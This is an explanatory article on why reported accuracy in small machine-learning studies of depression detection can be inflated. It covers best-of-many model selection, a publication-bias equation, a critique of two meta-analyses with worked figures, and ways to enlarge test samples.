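### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose researchers test several models on a group in which half the people are ill, and every model guesses at random. Each model has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best score will be higher, especially if the group is small. The table shows the average best score, assuming that the models guess independently.

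| People tested | Best of 20 useless models | Best of 100 useless models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 77% |
| 56 | 62% | 67% |
| 200 | 57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 54% |

Real models make many of the same mistakes, so trying 100 of them raises the best score by less than this. But a research team can easily try hundreds of versions. Neuberg, De Prisco and colleagues (2026), in *Automated speech analysis in depressive disorder*, started with 61 acoustic features from 185 DAIC-WOZ recordings and added linguistic and emotional ones. They compared six kinds of classifier, as well as ways of selecting features and balancing the two groups. Such a search doesn't inflate the reported accuracy if the researchers test their final choice on people whose data they didn't use in the search. With 185 people, setting aside enough of them for that test leaves few for training.

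Having many features also creates what *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* describes as blind spots in the data. Ten yes-or-no features can occur in 1,024 combinations, and 20 in about a million. A few hundred patients cannot cover them all, so a model may give wrong answers for combinations that nobody in the study had, and the errors will appear only when clinics start using it. The paper's example is Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, which its developers trained on as few as 106 cases for one type of cancer.

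### Larger samples and lower accuracy

Published studies often report lower accuracy with larger datasets, although a properly trained model should get better, or at least no worse, as its training data grow. In *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe their team members' analysis of 59 classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. Reported accuracy tended to fall as dataset size increased. They attribute this mainly to leakage and to researchers' freedom in choosing an analysis. Selective publication then makes the problem worse. They also cite an experiment in which 46 research teams given the same data and question produced widely different models and performance estimates.

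Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this explanation into an equation. The accuracy that a team obtains with *n* people is

accuracy = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*

*A* is the accuracy a model would approach with unlimited data. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so the middle term is the shortfall from having too few people, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is random, with a mean of *ζ*/√*n*, which represents overfitting to the test set, and a standard deviation of *c*/√*n*. Teams publish only if their accuracy exceeds some threshold.

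The next table applies the equation to one set of values from the paper's simulations (*A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45, *c* = 0.50), with an assumed publication threshold of 0.80.

| People | True accuracy | Average result obtained | Average result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The larger study has the better model but the lower published score. Saidi and colleagues also worked backwards from published results to estimate *A* for several conditions. They estimated 0.73 (interval 0.70 to 0.81) for telling people with schizophrenia from healthy people by brain scans. A separate study of 1,100 people reported 0.80, which is within that range. For autism, they estimated 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93), but a study of 1,026 people reported only 0.75, so even a corrected estimate can be too high.

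Bias may not fully explain why larger studies report lower accuracy. These studies often recruit at several sites and include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, so some of the fall in accuracy could be real. A clinic with varied patients would still be wrong to expect the accuracy that small studies report. The evidence that accuracy falls with sample size comes from studies of dementia and brain scans, and the two meta-analyses of depression detection from text did not find this pattern.

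### The Fisher meta-analysis

Fisher and colleagues reviewed 123 publications with 129 results, 73 of them from DAIC-WOZ and related datasets. These totals come from their November 2025 preprint. The figures in the published version, in *npj Digital Medicine*, may differ slightly, since Ishikawa and Duke cite the review for 131 results.

Pooled accuracy was 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.83) across 43 studies. Balanced accuracy, which could be calculated for only 16 studies, was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78). The smaller set of studies may explain part of the gap. But when most participants are healthy, a model that rarely flags anyone can also score high on plain accuracy, though not on balanced accuracy.

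Even 0.71 is probably optimistic, because when a study tested several models, Fisher and colleagues pooled only the best-performing one. The narrow interval around the pooled accuracy describes only the average across studies. Individual studies vary so much that, judging by the spread Fisher and colleagues report, a new one could have an accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 94%.

With so few independent studies, the two meta-analyses disagree about which methods work best. In Fisher and colleagues' review, features based on word lists had the highest pooled accuracy (0.86), ahead of transformers (0.81). Zhang and colleagues found that models using word or sentence vectors, including those from transformers, clearly outperformed models using traditional features such as word counts. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a few targeted signs of depression may be robust across settings, but their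 word-list estimate is based on five studies, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.93.

### High accuracy with few cases found

When cases are rare, a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of them, as one study in Fisher and colleagues' tables shows. De Hond and colleagues (2024) tried to predict depression from emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams. Only 127, or 3.1%, had a diagnosis of depression in their health records. The model had an accuracy of 92.5% and a sensitivity of 13%. Predicting that no patient had depression would have been more accurate, at 96.9%, because it would have been correct for 3,943 of the 4,070.

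If the split kept the proportions equal, about 42 of the 1,357 patients in the test set were depressed. The model would have found five or six of them and wrongly flagged about 66 others. Its balanced accuracy was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Fisher and colleagues list its precision as 0.925, the same as its accuracy, but this must be an error. Its F1 of 0.091 and its sensitivity imply a precision of about 0.07, or about one depressed patient in every 14 flagged.

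A test on more than a thousand people can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few of them are depressed. With about 42 depressed patients, the interval around an estimated sensitivity of 13% runs from roughly 5% to 28%.

### The search for publication bias

Fisher and colleagues found little sign of publication bias. Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report systematically different results, was not significant (*p* = 0.25). The trim-and-fill method estimated that no studies were missing. Sample size did not predict accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results were similar, with *p*-values of 0.28 for Egger's test and 0.91 for sample size.

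These tests look for differences between small and large studies. If researchers pick their best model in large studies as well as small ones, scores rise throughout the literature and the tests may detect nothing. Using accuracy as the outcome can also hide inflation in small studies. The emails study is one of the largest in the review, and its accuracy is high because few of its patients were depressed. Its high accuracy offsets any tendency for small studies to have the highest scores.

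The test also depends on each study's precision, which Fisher and colleagues calculated from the total sample instead of the people tested. For the emails study, they used 4,070 patients instead of 1,357. They also appear to have counted texts instead of people in some studies, because the 43 studies in the accuracy analysis have a combined sample of 40,983, while the whole review covers only 35,171 people. One study of therapy messages has 1,070 texts from 94 patients, and treating each text as a separate person would make the study look much more precise than it is.

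Zhang and colleagues' test has different weaknesses. They excluded papers from before 2024 that averaged less than one citation a year, which may have removed unimpressive results before they looked for missing ones. Only three of their 15 models had a sample of more than 200 people, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of sample size. They also counted three models from a Thai study as having separate groups of 80 people, but Fisher and colleagues list only 80 participants for that study, so the three results probably come from the same people.

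Finding no statistical sign of inflation is therefore weak evidence that published scores are accurate. It is some evidence against the idea that scores from the smallest depression studies are much more inflated than the rest.

### Which remedies add test people

To narrow the interval around a score, researchers need to test the model on more people whose condition is known independently of it. Only some of the usual proposals for dealing with scarce data supply such people.

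Pooling data from several sites gives a larger usable sample, provided the people are different and the labels mean the same thing. A 2023 study by Sood and colleagues, listed in Fisher and colleagues' tables, combined DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and a Chinese collection for a total of 626 participants. That total appears to count the DAIC-WOZ participants twice, since E-DAIC already includes them. If so, the pooled sample contains only 437 different people, and some may have been in both the training and test sets. The labels also came from two different questionnaires. A sounder approach is to train on all sites but one and test on the site left out, which also shows whether the model works with unfamiliar interviewers.

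Synthetic transcripts don't increase the number of people a model is tested on, because there is no real patient behind them to diagnose. They may still help with training by giving the model more varied examples. In a German study by Weber and colleagues, 61 of the 126 interviews were synthetic, and the other 65 came from 44 people. If all 126 interviews had come from different people, the confidence interval for the reported accuracy of 83% would be about 76% to 89%. With 44 people, the interval is roughly 69% to 93%.

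Using a prompted model does not enlarge a dataset, but it lets researchers test on people they would otherwise need for training. A researcher with E-DAIC can test a fixed prompt on all 275 participants instead of 56, which would narrow the confidence interval around an accuracy of 80% from 68–90% to 75–85%. Many tests of prompted models are still small. Fisher and colleagues list one with 53 people, 11 of them depressed, and another with 37 people. They did not require separate validation for prompted models, reasoning that such models are less likely to overfit because they have not been trained on the task. That holds only if researchers choose the prompt in advance, because trying dozens of prompts on the same people and reporting the best one inflates the score, just as trying dozens of classifiers does.

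Using fewer features would leave less room for such searches. Liss and Berisha (2024), in *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics*, recommend replacing large feature sets with a few measures, each designed to capture one clinically relevant property of speech and validated separately. Their example measures how precisely people with ALS, a motor neurone disease, articulate. Using fewer measures makes chance findings less likely, but researchers still need patients to validate each one.

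Reporting standards make a small or badly chosen test easier to recognise, but they do not make its results more reliable. Arnaout and colleagues found that 36% of the papers they reviewed did not discuss the limitations of their evaluation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear reporting may matter more than sample size, because the models in better-reported studies performed better. Their finding comes from 11 studies and does not show that reporting caused the difference.

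Questionnaires are the cheapest way to label a large sample. Rutowski and colleagues collected 15,950 responses from 11,000 people through an app and labelled them with the PHQ-8. Their model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, and the sample was large enough that chance can have had very little effect on those figures. However, the labels have all the errors that come from using a questionnaire cutoff to classify people as depressed.

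Researchers could combine the two kinds of label by giving everyone a questionnaire, then interviewing all the high scorers and a random sample of the low scorers. If 250 of 2,500 patients were depressed and the questionnaire had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, about 550 patients would score high. Interviewing them and 400 low scorers would take 950 interviews instead of 2,500 and would find about 220 of the depressed patients. Only about eight of those 220 would be low scorers, so researchers would learn little about the depressed patients a questionnaire misses.
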